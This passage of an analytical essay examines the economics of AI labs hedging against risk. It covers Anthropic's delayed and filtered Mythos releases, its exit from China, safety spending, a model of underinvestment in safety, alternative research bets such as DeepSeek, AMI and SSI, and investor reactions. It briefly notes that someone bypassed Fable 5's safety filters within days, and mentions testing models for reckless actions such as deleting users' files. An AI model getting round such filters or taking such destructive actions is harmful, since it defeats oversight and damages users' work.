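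The delay also used up part of Anthropic's lead. In early June, the company expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about three months later. If that release ended the lead, Anthropic had held it publicly for five months and kept its best model off the general market for about two of those months.

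How many customers this loses for good depends on how easily they switch. Amodei told Chang that Anthropic had never relied on customers staying out of inertia, and that having the best model matters most. If so, someone who left in April could easily return in June. *Anthropic* (2026), by the investment research firm PitchBook, takes the opposite view, estimating that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to 12 months, while switching costs last because companies build a lab's tools into their own systems. Those costs would have kept Anthropic's existing customers in place during the delay, but they would also make it hard to win over new customers who had chosen a rival in those nine weeks.

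Usage data may be worth more than the sales. Models increasingly improve through reinforcement learning, and Thompson argues that real use is the best source of material for it. He sees this as a major reason why labs sell subscriptions so cheaply. He cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that a $200 plan buys up to $8,000 worth of tokens from Anthropic or $14,000 worth from OpenAI. Those figures are based on list prices, and most subscribers presumably use much less, so the real subsidy is smaller. Still, a lab that subsidizes subscriptions partly to get usage data loses valuable data when it keeps its best model from ordinary users.

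Anthropic's own staff had been using Mythos since February, after a 24-hour review to check that the model wouldn't damage internal systems. The company concluded that Mythos did not speed up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, but it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. Any speedup began six weeks before Anthropic announced the model. Withholding the model from customers therefore did little to slow the race and gave no protection against accidents inside the lab.

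### Selling a restricted version

Anthropic said in late May that it had made "swift progress" on safeguards and would release models like Mythos to all customers within weeks, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). On June 2, a week before it released Fable 5, it wrote that it had not yet developed the highly robust safeguards it needed and that, as far as it knew, nobody else had either.

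These statements are easier to reconcile if Anthropic gave up on precision. It had said the problem was making safeguards both strong and precise, since defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. Fable 5 passes risky requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the filters were "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so some legitimate scientific and security work would also go to the weaker model. These filters let Anthropic sell its best model for most purposes.

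Somebody found a way around the filters within days, and the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, which led the company to withdraw both new models until July. Since then, Anthropic has kept selling two versions. It offers the less restricted version to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, its page for the November model. In October, the company introduced three levels of access for security professionals. Vetting takes staff time, but it recovers some of the sales that the filters block.

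Some of Fable 5's restrictions protected Anthropic's business as well as the public. The company initially made the model less useful, without disclosing it, to anyone building a competing frontier model. It said it did this for safety, to avoid speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. Anthropic estimated that the restriction affected about 0.03% of traffic. If revenue is proportional to traffic, that would be roughly $5 million of its third-quarter revenue. The company soon dropped the secrecy, and Fable 5 now openly passes such requests to Opus 4.8.

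Another rule affected far more customers. Anthropic began keeping all Fable 5 usage data for 30 days to catch people trying to get around the filters, including data from businesses whose data it had promised not to keep. It said it would not train on the data. Mowshowitz lists this rule among the reasons for Anthropic's weaker growth in the third quarter, along with several models that people disliked and strong competition from Astra. Growth that quarter was $1.4 billion lower than in the previous quarter. If the rule caused even a tenth of that drop, it cost Anthropic $140 million in three months. Nobody outside the company can separate these causes, but the restrictions on Fable 5 may eventually cost more than the nine-week delay, because they continue for as long as Anthropic sells the model.

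### Leaving the Chinese market

Anthropic also cut off access to its models from China. Amodei told Chang that this cost several hundred million dollars, a significant fraction of the company's revenue at the time.

By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was earning $500 million in less than three days, but its Chinese business would presumably have grown too had it stayed. If China would now bring in 5% of revenue, a figure chosen only for illustration, leaving costs about $3.4 billion a year at the third quarter's rate. A lab that leaves a market loses that revenue for as long as it stays out, whereas it can still sell a delayed model later.

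Amodei's reasons were partly political. He has long argued that it would be bad for democracy if China led in AI. Leaving also makes it harder for Chinese developers to copy Anthropic's models. So only part of the lost revenue is a cost of hedging against the dangers of AI, and the rest is the cost of gaining an advantage over Chinese developers.

Anthropic might have lost some of this revenue anyway. Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, found warnings in Anthropic's prospectus that the US government could restrict AI companies' dealings with Chinese customers, and that the Chinese government could limit access to American models in return. If the US imposes such restrictions, Anthropic's rivals will have to give up the same business, and Anthropic will have lost only what it could have earned before then.

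### How much labs spend on safety

Figures for safety budgets are scarce and hard to compare. In Gan's model, safety research gets 5% of a lab's compute, but that figure is an assumption. The best-known public commitment is OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people.

The words "by then" limit the pledge to a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 compute. If the company's compute tripled every year, as its spending did between 2025 and 2026, that amount would be only 0.7% of the 2026 total. A fifth of its 2026 compute would cost about $10 billion, more than a quarter of its annualized revenue. If a lab fixes the amount in advance, a large-sounding pledge can therefore become a small share of its compute within a few years.

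Anthropic has published a few individual costs. The free usage for its Mythos partners and $4 million in donations to groups that maintain open-source software together came to less than 1% of its second-quarter revenue, even with the usage valued at list prices. The 24-hour review before its staff could use Mythos was also a small burden. Moving about 150 product engineers to security work during the year was probably a larger sacrifice, since they would otherwise have been building things to sell.

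Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as safety work. Anthropic tests whether its models take reckless actions, such as destroying a user's files. That work helps prevent disasters, but customers also want a model that doesn't delete their files. A lab could report a large safety budget made up mostly of work it would have done anyway.

Anthropic has legal room to spend more than profit alone would justify. It is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This duty does not set a minimum for spending. In the same filing, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Mowshowitz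 thinks the company still played down the danger and its willingness to pay real costs for safety.

### Why a lab may spend too little

A lab can underinvest in safety even when its customers would pay for more of it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows how, using a model of one AI provider that serves several competing businesses. If the AI gives bad advice or insults somebody, the business that deployed it loses money.

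The provider first decides how much to spend on safety. Each business then negotiates its own fee with the provider, decides how much safety training to add, and competes with the others for customers. A business's cost per unit of output is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the provider's safety data, k is the data the business adds, and a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model. The size of b shows how much accidents cost, and β how quickly more data prevents them. Because ρ is less than 1, the provider's general data are less useful to each business than data about its own work. But the provider's data help every business at once.

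Suppose there are ten businesses, a unit of data costs the same for everybody, and ρ is 0.5. With n units from the provider, each business can do without √n units of its own, so together they save 10√n. One more unit from the provider saves 5/√n, which is more than its cost of 1 until n reaches 25, the best amount for the industry as a whole.

The provider stops well short of the best amount because it has already paid for the safety work by the time it negotiates fees, so it can't threaten to withhold the work unless the businesses cover the full cost. If both sides bargain equally well and the businesses pay by subscription, the provider collects half of the savings. After n units, one more earns it 2.5/√n, so it stops at 6.25 units, a quarter of the best amount. The ten businesses would gain by jointly paying for more, but each negotiates alone.

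Charging by the token makes the problem worse, because higher fees discourage use and so reduce what the provider can collect. In the same example, when the businesses' products are moderately close substitutes, the provider stops at about 4 units. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from customers who pay by use, so this version is closer to its situation.

In the example, the businesses make up for part of the shortfall by buying their own safety data, as long as accidents are costly enough for them to buy any. Competition leads them to spend more than would maximize the industry's total profit, since each wants lower costs than the others. The shortfall then mostly wastes money, because ten businesses separately pay for work that the provider could have done once. If the businesses in a market buy no safety data, the provider's underspending can leave the AI less safe.

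Tsoy finds that a legal minimum would raise safety spending, though a very strict one could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. A subsidy would avoid both risks but would require public money.

The model deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks, which probably make the problem worse for a frontier lab. The victims of a major cyberattack may never have bought anything from the lab, so they have no fee to negotiate. But the provider in Tsoy's model has no competitors, and accidents don't damage its reputation. A real lab can lose customers after an accident, which gives it a reason to spend more on safety than the model predicts.

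### Whether safety sells

Thompson goes further and argues that safety is a commercial advantage for Anthropic. In his account, it helps the company attract researchers and gives it a respectable reason to do things that are good for business, such as keeping customers' data and refusing to help competitors. He thinks the strategy works because Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe they take the danger more seriously than anyone else, and he compares this to Apple's habit of presenting self-interested decisions as good for its users.

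Amodei agrees that safety and business mostly fit together, though he describes this more kindly. He told Chang that Anthropic chose to sell mainly to businesses partly because those customers care about trust and long relationships, while consumer products give labs an incentive to keep people hooked. Shakarian's comment about security officers also supports this view. A bank that used Mythos to fix its own software has seen a practical benefit from Anthropic's caution.

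The timing of Anthropic's growth gives less support to Thompson's argument. According to Nolan, the company's annualized revenue rose by 58% in March, before it announced Mythos. Revenue rose by about another 57% between early April and May. Growth therefore showed no obvious jump after the announcement, although a shortage of compute could have hidden one. PitchBook credits the company's strength mainly to its coding tool Claude Code, which it says has 54% of the market for business coding. Programmers could well have chosen Claude Code because it writes good code, regardless of what they thought of Anthropic's views on catastrophe.

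Thompson also wrote that if the 30-day data rule did not drive away many customers, Anthropic would probably start training on the data eventually. According to Mowshowitz, the rule did hurt, which suggests that customers do not accept every inconvenience just because a lab calls it safety. If Anthropic started training on the data, Thompson's view that safety is a convenient justification would look much stronger.

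Thompson's argument works best for measures that directly benefit customers, such as security testing and reliable behavior. A lab would pay for many of those even if it didn't fear catastrophe, so they are hardly a hedge. Nolan reported in April that OpenAI was already planning a similar limited release for a product with advanced cybersecurity skills. Rivals have much more reason to copy a measure that impresses large customers than one that drives them away.

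## Backing a different technical route or a longer timeline

A lab that thinks its rivals have the wrong method, or expect results too soon, can put some or all of its research money into a different kind of AI, whereas buying less compute, slowing down or holding back models would keep it working on the same kind as its rivals. The consensus view began as a minority opinion that one lab backed.

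### OpenAI's bet on scale

In 2018 OpenAI was a nonprofit whose best-known projects were a robot hand and a program that played the video game Dota 2. That June it published GPT-1, which had learned to predict the next word in a large collection of books. The model had 117 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Four months later Google published BERT, which predicts a missing word from the text on both sides of it. BERT scored 80.5 on a standard set of language tests, compared with 72.8 for GPT-1, and a version of BERT about the same size as GPT-1 also beat it. Much of the field adopted Google's approach, but OpenAI kept training models to predict the next word and made them bigger.

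Many specialists doubted that a language model of any size could learn to understand language from text alone. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. The Association for Computational Linguistics gave their paper an award that July. In December, the machine learning conference NeurIPS gave one of its best-paper awards to OpenAI's paper on GPT-3.

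OpenAI could test its idea cheaply before spending much on it.

| Model | Published | Parameters | Rough cost of the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 117 million | $12,000 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | $43,000 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | $4.6 million |

The GPT-1 figure assumes a rent of $2 an hour for each of the eight chips that OpenAI used for a month. The researcher Andrej Karpathy made the GPT-2 estimate, and the cloud company Lambda made the GPT-3 estimate. All three estimates leave out salaries and failed experiments.

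Before GPT-3, a group at OpenAI that included Amodei trained many small models and measured how well each predicted text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), they reported that the prediction error, or loss, fell along a smooth curve as compute increased:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Here L is the loss and C is the compute. If the lab chooses the model's size well, ten times as much compute cuts the loss by 11%, and a thousand times as much cuts it by 29%. OpenAI therefore had a fair idea of how well GPT-3 would predict text before paying to train it.

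The loss curve did not show what the model would be able to do. GPT-3 got nearly every two-digit addition problem right, while a version with 13 billion parameters got about half right. OpenAI tested the curve carefully, but it was also lucky that a lower loss turned out to be so useful.

OpenAI's bet on language models cost far more than the training runs. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 because it expected to need billions of dollars, much of it for compute, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. OpenAI had given up being a pure nonprofit for a method that might have stopped improving with the next larger model. Language models began as one of several projects at OpenAI, which kept other research going for a while and closed its robotics team only around 2021.

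Other companies were building larger models. Microsoft announced one with 17 billion parameters in February 2020, a tenth the size of GPT-3. But few researchers believed in scale as strongly as OpenAI did. In a 2022 survey of language researchers by Julian Michael and colleagues, only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in their field, though respondents had guessed that 47% would agree.

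By 2022, Google and its sister lab DeepMind had also trained very large models, which showed that OpenAI's results could be repeated. OpenAI had been right about scale, but DeepMind showed that it had made its models too big for their training data. DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat a model four times as large that had used the same compute, because Chinchilla had trained on much more text. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, persuaded most people outside the field that scaling worked.

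### DeepSeek and the $5.6 million model

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, bet on efficiency partly because American export rules barred it from buying Nvidia's best chips. It trained on the H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that the lab's problem was never money but "bans on shipments of advanced chips", according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

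DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, on January 20, 2025. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day as investors worried that frontier models might need far fewer chips than expected. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) contained the figure that alarmed them.

| Stage of training V3 | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
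|---|---|---|
| Learning from 14.8 trillion tokens of text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Learning to handle longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final training to make it useful | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek ran the job on 2,048 chips in its own cluster, and the total doesn't measure what it paid for them. DeepSeek also stated that the total excluded its earlier research and experiments. The total also excludes salaries and the extra training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later said cost $294,000. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history, about 90 times the total for the training job.

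Still, the saving on the final run was real, since Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 11 times as many hours. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* points out that Llama used 30.84 million hours on better chips and performed no better.

Most of the difference in chip-hours comes from a design called a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the model. The compute for a training run is roughly six times the number of parameters each token uses, times the number of tokens. Both labs trained on about 15 trillion tokens, but Meta's Llama used all 405 billion of its parameters for each token, while DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion of its 671 billion. Llama therefore needed about 10.9 times as much compute, almost exactly the ratio of chip-hours. DeepSeek's other engineering, such as doing much of the arithmetic at lower precision, kept its restricted chips about as productive per hour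 as Meta's.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checked DeepSeek's figures against the usual formulas, which predicted 2.5 million chip-hours for a model with V3's design. This is close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported, and the paper concludes that DeepSeek had not evaded the scaling laws. DeepSeek's methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, but it published them, so a lab with ten times as many chips can use them too. Although V3 was strong evidence that labs had been wasting compute, it was therefore only weak evidence that they needed less of it.

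Even if compute decides the race, DeepSeek also risked unusually little by betting on efficiency, because it couldn't have bought the best chips anyway. An American lab that gave up a large chip order to do the same research would have risked much more.

By late 2026, DeepSeek's annualized revenue had reached $1 billion, more than double the figure of a few months earlier, partly because of a price increase, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. That is about 1.5% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter.

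DeepSeek took its first outside money only in 2026. It raised about 51 billion yuan (over $7 billion) by the end of June, including about 20 billion from Liang himself, according to 孔 (2026), in *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑*. In October it completed a second round of $15 billion, nearly double its original target, and was preparing to list in Shanghai, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). The round valued it at $86 billion, according to Коммерсантъ's *Состояние основателя DeepSeek выросло до $55 млрд* (2026). TechNode expects the money to help pay for more computing infrastructure, even though DeepSeek is the lab best known for doing more with fewer chips.

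### Bets that failed

Cyc is probably the longest-running bet on a different kind of AI. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 on the theory that a machine needs common sense before it can learn much by itself, and that people would have to write it down. This was a respectable opinion at the time, but Lenat kept to it for decades after most of the field had moved on to machines that learn from data. Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project puts the total at about 30 million hand-written rules, 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. Cyc never learned by itself on the scale Lenat had hoped for.

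Vicarious, founded in 2010, tried to copy the brain's visual system. In 2017 it published a paper in *Science* on a program that solved CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots. The program needed about 300 times less training data than a conventional neural network. Vicarious never extended this success to general intelligence and moved into industrial robotics. An Alphabet robotics company bought it in 2022 for about $100 million, less than investors had put in.

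Adept was right about AI agents, but early. It set out in 2022 to build AI that could operate software on a user's behalf, and raised about $415 million. In June 2024, Amazon hired its chief executive and much of its team. Adept said that continuing to build its own models would have required devoting much of its attention to fundraising. Within two years, agents were among the leading labs' most important products.

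Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion to build a friendly personal chatbot. In March 2024 it announced a model that came close to OpenAI's GPT-4 and said that training it had taken 40% as much compute. Less than two weeks later Microsoft hired most of its staff, and Inflection stopped building frontier models. Its efficiency claim drew far less attention than DeepSeek's later did. The saving was smaller, and Inflection had not released the model for others to download and test.

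### AMI Labs and world models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist. His new company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July he again called large language models a dead end.

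One of LeCun's arguments concerns how errors accumulate. A language model writes one token at a time. Suppose that each token has a small chance e of sending the answer irretrievably wrong, and that these chances are independent. An answer of n tokens then stays correct with probability

(1 − e)^n

If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making the answer wrong, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer is almost never correct.

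LeCun's arithmetic is right, and long tasks would be impossible if errors stayed common and permanent. But current models can often notice a mistake and go back, and AI now succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three hours. If such a task takes 10,000 tokens, the formula implies only about one unrecoverable error in every 45,000 tokens.

His argument about data has held up better. In talks he has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly two megabytes a second through the eyes, or about 10^14 bytes in total. That is similar to the amount of text used to train a large language model. Yet the child understands everyday physics well enough to clear a table, which is still hard for robots. The comparison is loose, because video repeats itself far more than text does and evolution gives the child a head start, but it suggests text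 is a poor source for some kinds of knowledge.

LeCun therefore wants AI to learn a world model, an internal simulation that predicts what will happen next and what its own actions would change. His proposed design is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Consider a video of a glass sliding off a table. A generative model tries to produce the next frames in full, including every splash, most of which nobody could predict. In JEPA, an encoder E turns each clip into a short list of numbers, and a predictor P works from those numbers alone. Training makes this error small:

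‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖²

Here x is the clip so far and y is what follows. The encoder can drop the splashes and keep the fact that the glass falls. It could also give the same numbers for every clip, in which case the error would be zero and the model would learn nothing. Much of the research on JEPA is about preventing this collapse.

The public evidence is promising but limited. In June 2025, while LeCun was still at Meta, the company released V-JEPA 2, which was trained on more than a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of robot data. Robot arms using it succeeded in picking up and moving unfamiliar objects 65–80% of the time. According to Tech Times, preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 gave a proof supporting JEPA's training target but also found that current models remain brittle.

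AMI planned to do only research in its first year, according to 虎嗅网's *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (2026). By late September it had not disclosed what it would sell. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reports that even partners and suppliers of companies like AMI sometimes don't know exactly what those companies are working on, and suggests that they fear being copied.

World Labs, a rival founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, has been more open. On September 1 it introduced Atlas, a model that can turn a few photographs into a three-dimensional scene or a minute of video. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes the model as a type of transformer, the design behind language models, and says its results improve with more training compute. A lab can evidently bet on world models and still agree with the consensus about compute. Atlas also generates images directly, which LeCun wants to avoid. AMI researcher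 Pascale Fung argued at a conference in July that JEPA has a structural advantage over generative models, as 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* reports, but AMI hasn't released a product that would let outsiders compare the two.

Progress in robotics may settle part of this dispute fairly soon. If the laundry-folding robots that Erdil expects in 2027 arrive on time and run on conventional models, much of LeCun's case for a separate route will no longer hold.

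### Safe Superintelligence and the longer wait

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, helped start the scaling era and now thinks it is over. He founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. They promised that the company's only product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would release nothing before then.

In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever called 2012–2020 an age of research and 2020–2025 an age of scaling. According to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), he argued that more data and compute would still bring progress, but no longer the fundamental leaps of the previous decade. He thinks the main problem is that models generalize much worse than people. He compared them to a student who excels at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice, but has a worse career than a more gifted student who does well after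 100 hours. He expected it to take five to 20 years to build AI that learns as well as a person.

Sutskever also argued that a lab can test a new idea without a giant cluster. He pointed out that AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program he helped build, used two chips, and that the researchers who invented the transformer used no more than 64 for any experiment. A small lab could therefore look for the next such idea while its rivals used most of their compute to serve customers.

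Progress in the year since that interview has cast doubt on Sutskever's dating. Conventional labs have beaten nearly every forecast, including in mathematics, where a model must do more than repeat what it has read. But some of those gains came from new training methods, which he could reasonably count as research. The weakness he identified also remains, as even Patel accepts.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) had raised more than $7 billion by July and was valued at $32 billion, according to PitchBook data cited in SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). It had released no notable model or paper. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia invested in July after getting a rare look at SSI's research, and that the deal was meant to let SSI increase its compute tenfold within 12 months.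 Sutskever told Bloomberg that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up".

Nvidia's investment in SSI is some evidence that the research is good, since Nvidia's staff saw work that nobody else could. But Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the investment at about $5 billion and predicts that Nvidia will earn it back by selling chips to SSI, so Nvidia would need less confidence in the research than an ordinary investor.

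Rumors of SSI's first model spread in August, the month in which Gavin Baker, one of its investors, had said it would appear. According to Globes, experts believed SSI had found a way for a model to keep updating its parameters as it reads, so that it retains what it learns. Today's models mostly forget a conversation when it ends, and earlier attempts to fix this made them lose knowledge or safety training. If SSI has solved this problem, it has something every other lab wants. It would also have a new safety problem, because a model that keeps changing may no longer behave as it did when the lab tested it.

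In August, the forecasting company FutureSearch gave only an 8% chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026, and a 42% chance that it would still have shown nothing by the end of 2028.

Waiting is expensive even for a lab with just over 50 employees. Sutskever's range is five to 20 years, and $7 billion comes to $1.4 billion a year over five years or $350 million a year over 20. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. A tenfold increase in compute makes sense if SSI expects results within a few years, but if they take closer to 20, it will have to raise money many more times.

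### How many successes to expect by chance

OpenAI and DeepSeek are famous because their bets worked, so their success doesn't show how often such bets work. Suppose that twenty labs each back a different unorthodox idea with a 10% chance of success. On average two will succeed, and the chance of at least one success is 88%. If each lab spends $1 billion and a success is worth $5 billion, the twenty labs spend $20 billion to create, on average, $10 billion of value. Every bet was a bad one, even though journalists will probably describe the founders who succeeded as visionaries.

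The real number of labs is larger. Investors use the word neolab for a company that does research first and looks for products later. The venture capital firm Leonis Capital counted 119 of them, which had raised $94.3 billion since 2024, mostly without any revenue, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* counts more than 40, with $40 billion raised. The count depends heavily on the definition, and many neolabs don't dissent from the consensus at all.

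| Chance for each lab | Expected successes among 20 | Chance of at least one among 20 | Expected successes among 119 | Value each success needs to cover $94.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | 33% | 2.4 | $40 billion |
| 5% | 1 | 64% | 6 | $16 billion |
| 10% | 2 | 88% | 12 | $8 billion |

If 119 labs each have a 2% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 91%. A spectacular result from one neolab in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence about the other 118.

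These figures assume that the labs succeed or fail independently. If all twenty labs were betting on the same idea, the expected number of successes would still be two, but there would be a 90% chance of none. Labs working on world models are somewhere in between, since they share some assumptions and disagree about others.

High valuations shouldn't count as successes here. 虎嗅网 found nine AI companies that had reached valuations above $1 billion within six months of their founding in 2026, and only one, which sold robot hands, was making a profit.

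### What the successful bets shared

OpenAI and DeepSeek both got useful evidence before making their largest commitments. OpenAI measured its scaling curve on small models, and the results from each GPT model justified paying for the next. DeepSeek had already used its main design ideas in V2, an earlier and smaller model. Both labs also published results that outsiders could check. OpenAI at first withheld the largest GPT-2 model but later sold access to GPT-3, while DeepSeek let anyone download its models.

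An early test is valuable even if it is unreliable. In the earlier example, two of the twenty labs have a sound idea. A $10 million test passes a sound idea 80% of the time and an unsound one 20% of the time. On average, 1.6 sound ideas and 3.6 unsound ones will pass.

| | Fund all twenty | Test first, then fund those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of tests | None | $0.2 billion |
| Cost of full projects at $1 billion each | $20 billion | $5.2 billion |
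| Successes | 2 | 1.6 |
| Cost per success | $10 billion | $3.4 billion |

An idea that has passed its test still has only a 31% chance of succeeding. Vicarious's CAPTCHA solver, for example, was cheap, impressive and open to inspection, but solving CAPTCHAs turned out to reveal little about general intelligence. OpenAI's test was better because it measured the same quantity at every model size, so the lab could see whether the trend was holding.

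The two winners also benefited from what the rest of the industry was learning, because both used standard chips and the transformer. If DeepSeek's efficiency work had disappointed, the company would still have had an ordinary language model to sell. AMI has less to fall back on if JEPA fails. SSI is harder to judge because it has shown so little, but its plan to buy ten times as much compute suggests that it has not moved very far from the consensus.

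A rich lab can fund this kind of hedge without risking the company. Meta planned to invest up to $135 billion in 2026. Twenty $10 million tests would cost about 0.15% of that, and all the money AMI has raised is less than 1% of it. Meta had this hedge while LeCun worked there, and lost much of it when he left.

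## How investors treat labs that depart from the consensus

Most labs depend on investors for money, so investors can make any of these hedges more expensive. They can demand a higher return, put less into the next funding round, press the board to change the plan or replace the chief executive, or sell their shares.

If investors require even a slightly higher return from a lab, its owners must give up more of the company to raise the same amount. Suppose a lab will earn $10 billion next year, its profits will grow by 5% a year indefinitely, and investors want a return of 10% a year. The lab is worth $10 billion / (0.10 − 0.05), or $200 billion. If its caution makes investors want 11%, it is worth $167 billion and must sell 12% of itself instead of 10% to raise $20 billion. After five such rounds, the original owners have 53% of the company instead of 59%. A company that funds itself entirely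 from profits avoids this dilution.

Investors may pay less for a lab that hedges because they expect the hedge to lose money, not because they are penalizing dissent. In the earlier example of a lab deciding whether to hedge, following the consensus was worth 160p − 60 and hedging was worth 50p + 10, where p is the chance of fast progress. Investors who put p at 80% would pay 68 for a lab that follows the consensus and 50 for one that hedges. They would be penalizing dissent only if they paid less than 50 for the hedging lab. Investors who put p at 50% would pay more for the hedging lab, 35 against 20.

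### Share prices and spending plans

The most frequent evidence comes from listed companies, because they update their spending plans every quarter and investors respond within hours. If investors wanted every company to follow the consensus, a company's shares would tend to rise when it announced plans to spend more. The table shows some of the larger share-price reactions, along with those for other companies that reported at the same time.

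| Date | Company | Spending news | Shares that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 27, 2022 | Meta | Planned up to $39 billion for 2023 | −25% |
| February 2, 2023 | Meta | Cut that to at most $33 billion | +23% |
| April 25, 2024 | Meta | Raised its 2024 plan to as much as $40 billion | −11% |
| July 31, 2025 | Meta | Signaled another large increase for 2026 | +11% |
| October 30, 2025 | Meta | Expected a notably larger increase in 2026 than in 2025 | −11% |
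| October 30, 2025 | Alphabet | Raised its 2025 plan to $91–93 billion | +2.5% |
| October 30, 2025 | Microsoft | Spent a record $35 billion in a quarter | −3% |
| January 29, 2026 | Meta | Planned $115–135 billion for 2026 | +10% |
| January 29, 2026 | Microsoft | Spent a record $37.5 billion in a quarter | −10% |
| October 22, 2026 | Meta | Raised its spending outlook | −6% |

Investors pressed Meta to spend less. Its shares fell four of the six times it planned to spend more, and jumped the one time it cut spending. In October 2022, investors were also upset about falling revenue and Meta's losses on virtual reality. Two days before Meta reported results that month, Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter Capital published an open letter asking it to cut annual capital spending by at least $5 billion and staff costs by a fifth.

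Investors seem to care most about whether revenue is keeping up with spending. In January 2026 Meta announced a far bigger spending increase than the one they had disliked in October, but its advertising sales were growing quickly. Growth in Microsoft's cloud business had slowed slightly. Alphabet and Microsoft can also rent spare capacity to cloud customers, whereas Meta's shareholders have had to trust that AI will pay for itself mainly through better advertising.

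The most recent reaction shows that one day's share price proves little. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported that Meta's third-quarter revenue grew by 26% and its capital spending nearly doubled, while legal settlements reduced its profit. Early on October 22, a Euronews headline, *Meta shares jump 5% as AI investments fuel revenue growth* (2026), credited AI spending for a rise in the shares, but *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat* (Moadel, 2026), published before the American market opened, blamed AI spending for a fall.

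When FinancialContent published *Why Meta (META) shares are getting obliterated today* (2026), Meta was down 6.2%, Amazon 4.1% and Nvidia 3.9%. If investors' only objection had been that Meta was buying too many chips, Nvidia should have gained. Perhaps two percentage points of Meta's fall were specific to the company, and the settlements may explain some of that.

Meta's cut in 2023 is the only deliberate one in the table, and it came before most investors had accepted the consensus. Microsoft lowered its forecast in October 2026 because suppliers delivered late, so investors' reaction is weak evidence of how they would treat a company that chose to hold back.

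### Apple

Apple chose to hold back on capital spending. In the financial year that ended in September 2025, it spent $12.7 billion on property and equipment, or 3% of its revenue. Alphabet, which had about the same revenue, spent about 23% in calendar 2025. At Alphabet's rate, Apple would have spent roughly $80 billion more, which is slightly less than the $91 billion or so it spent buying back its own shares.

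Apple had also fallen behind in AI products. In June 2024 it showed a version of Siri that could use personal information and act inside apps, and in March 2025 it postponed those features. A shareholder sued that June, accusing Apple of misleading investors about how soon the features would arrive. In July two analysts at the research firm LightShed Partners called for Apple to replace Tim Cook as chief executive, arguing that it needed someone focused more on products than on logistics, but Cook kept his job that year.

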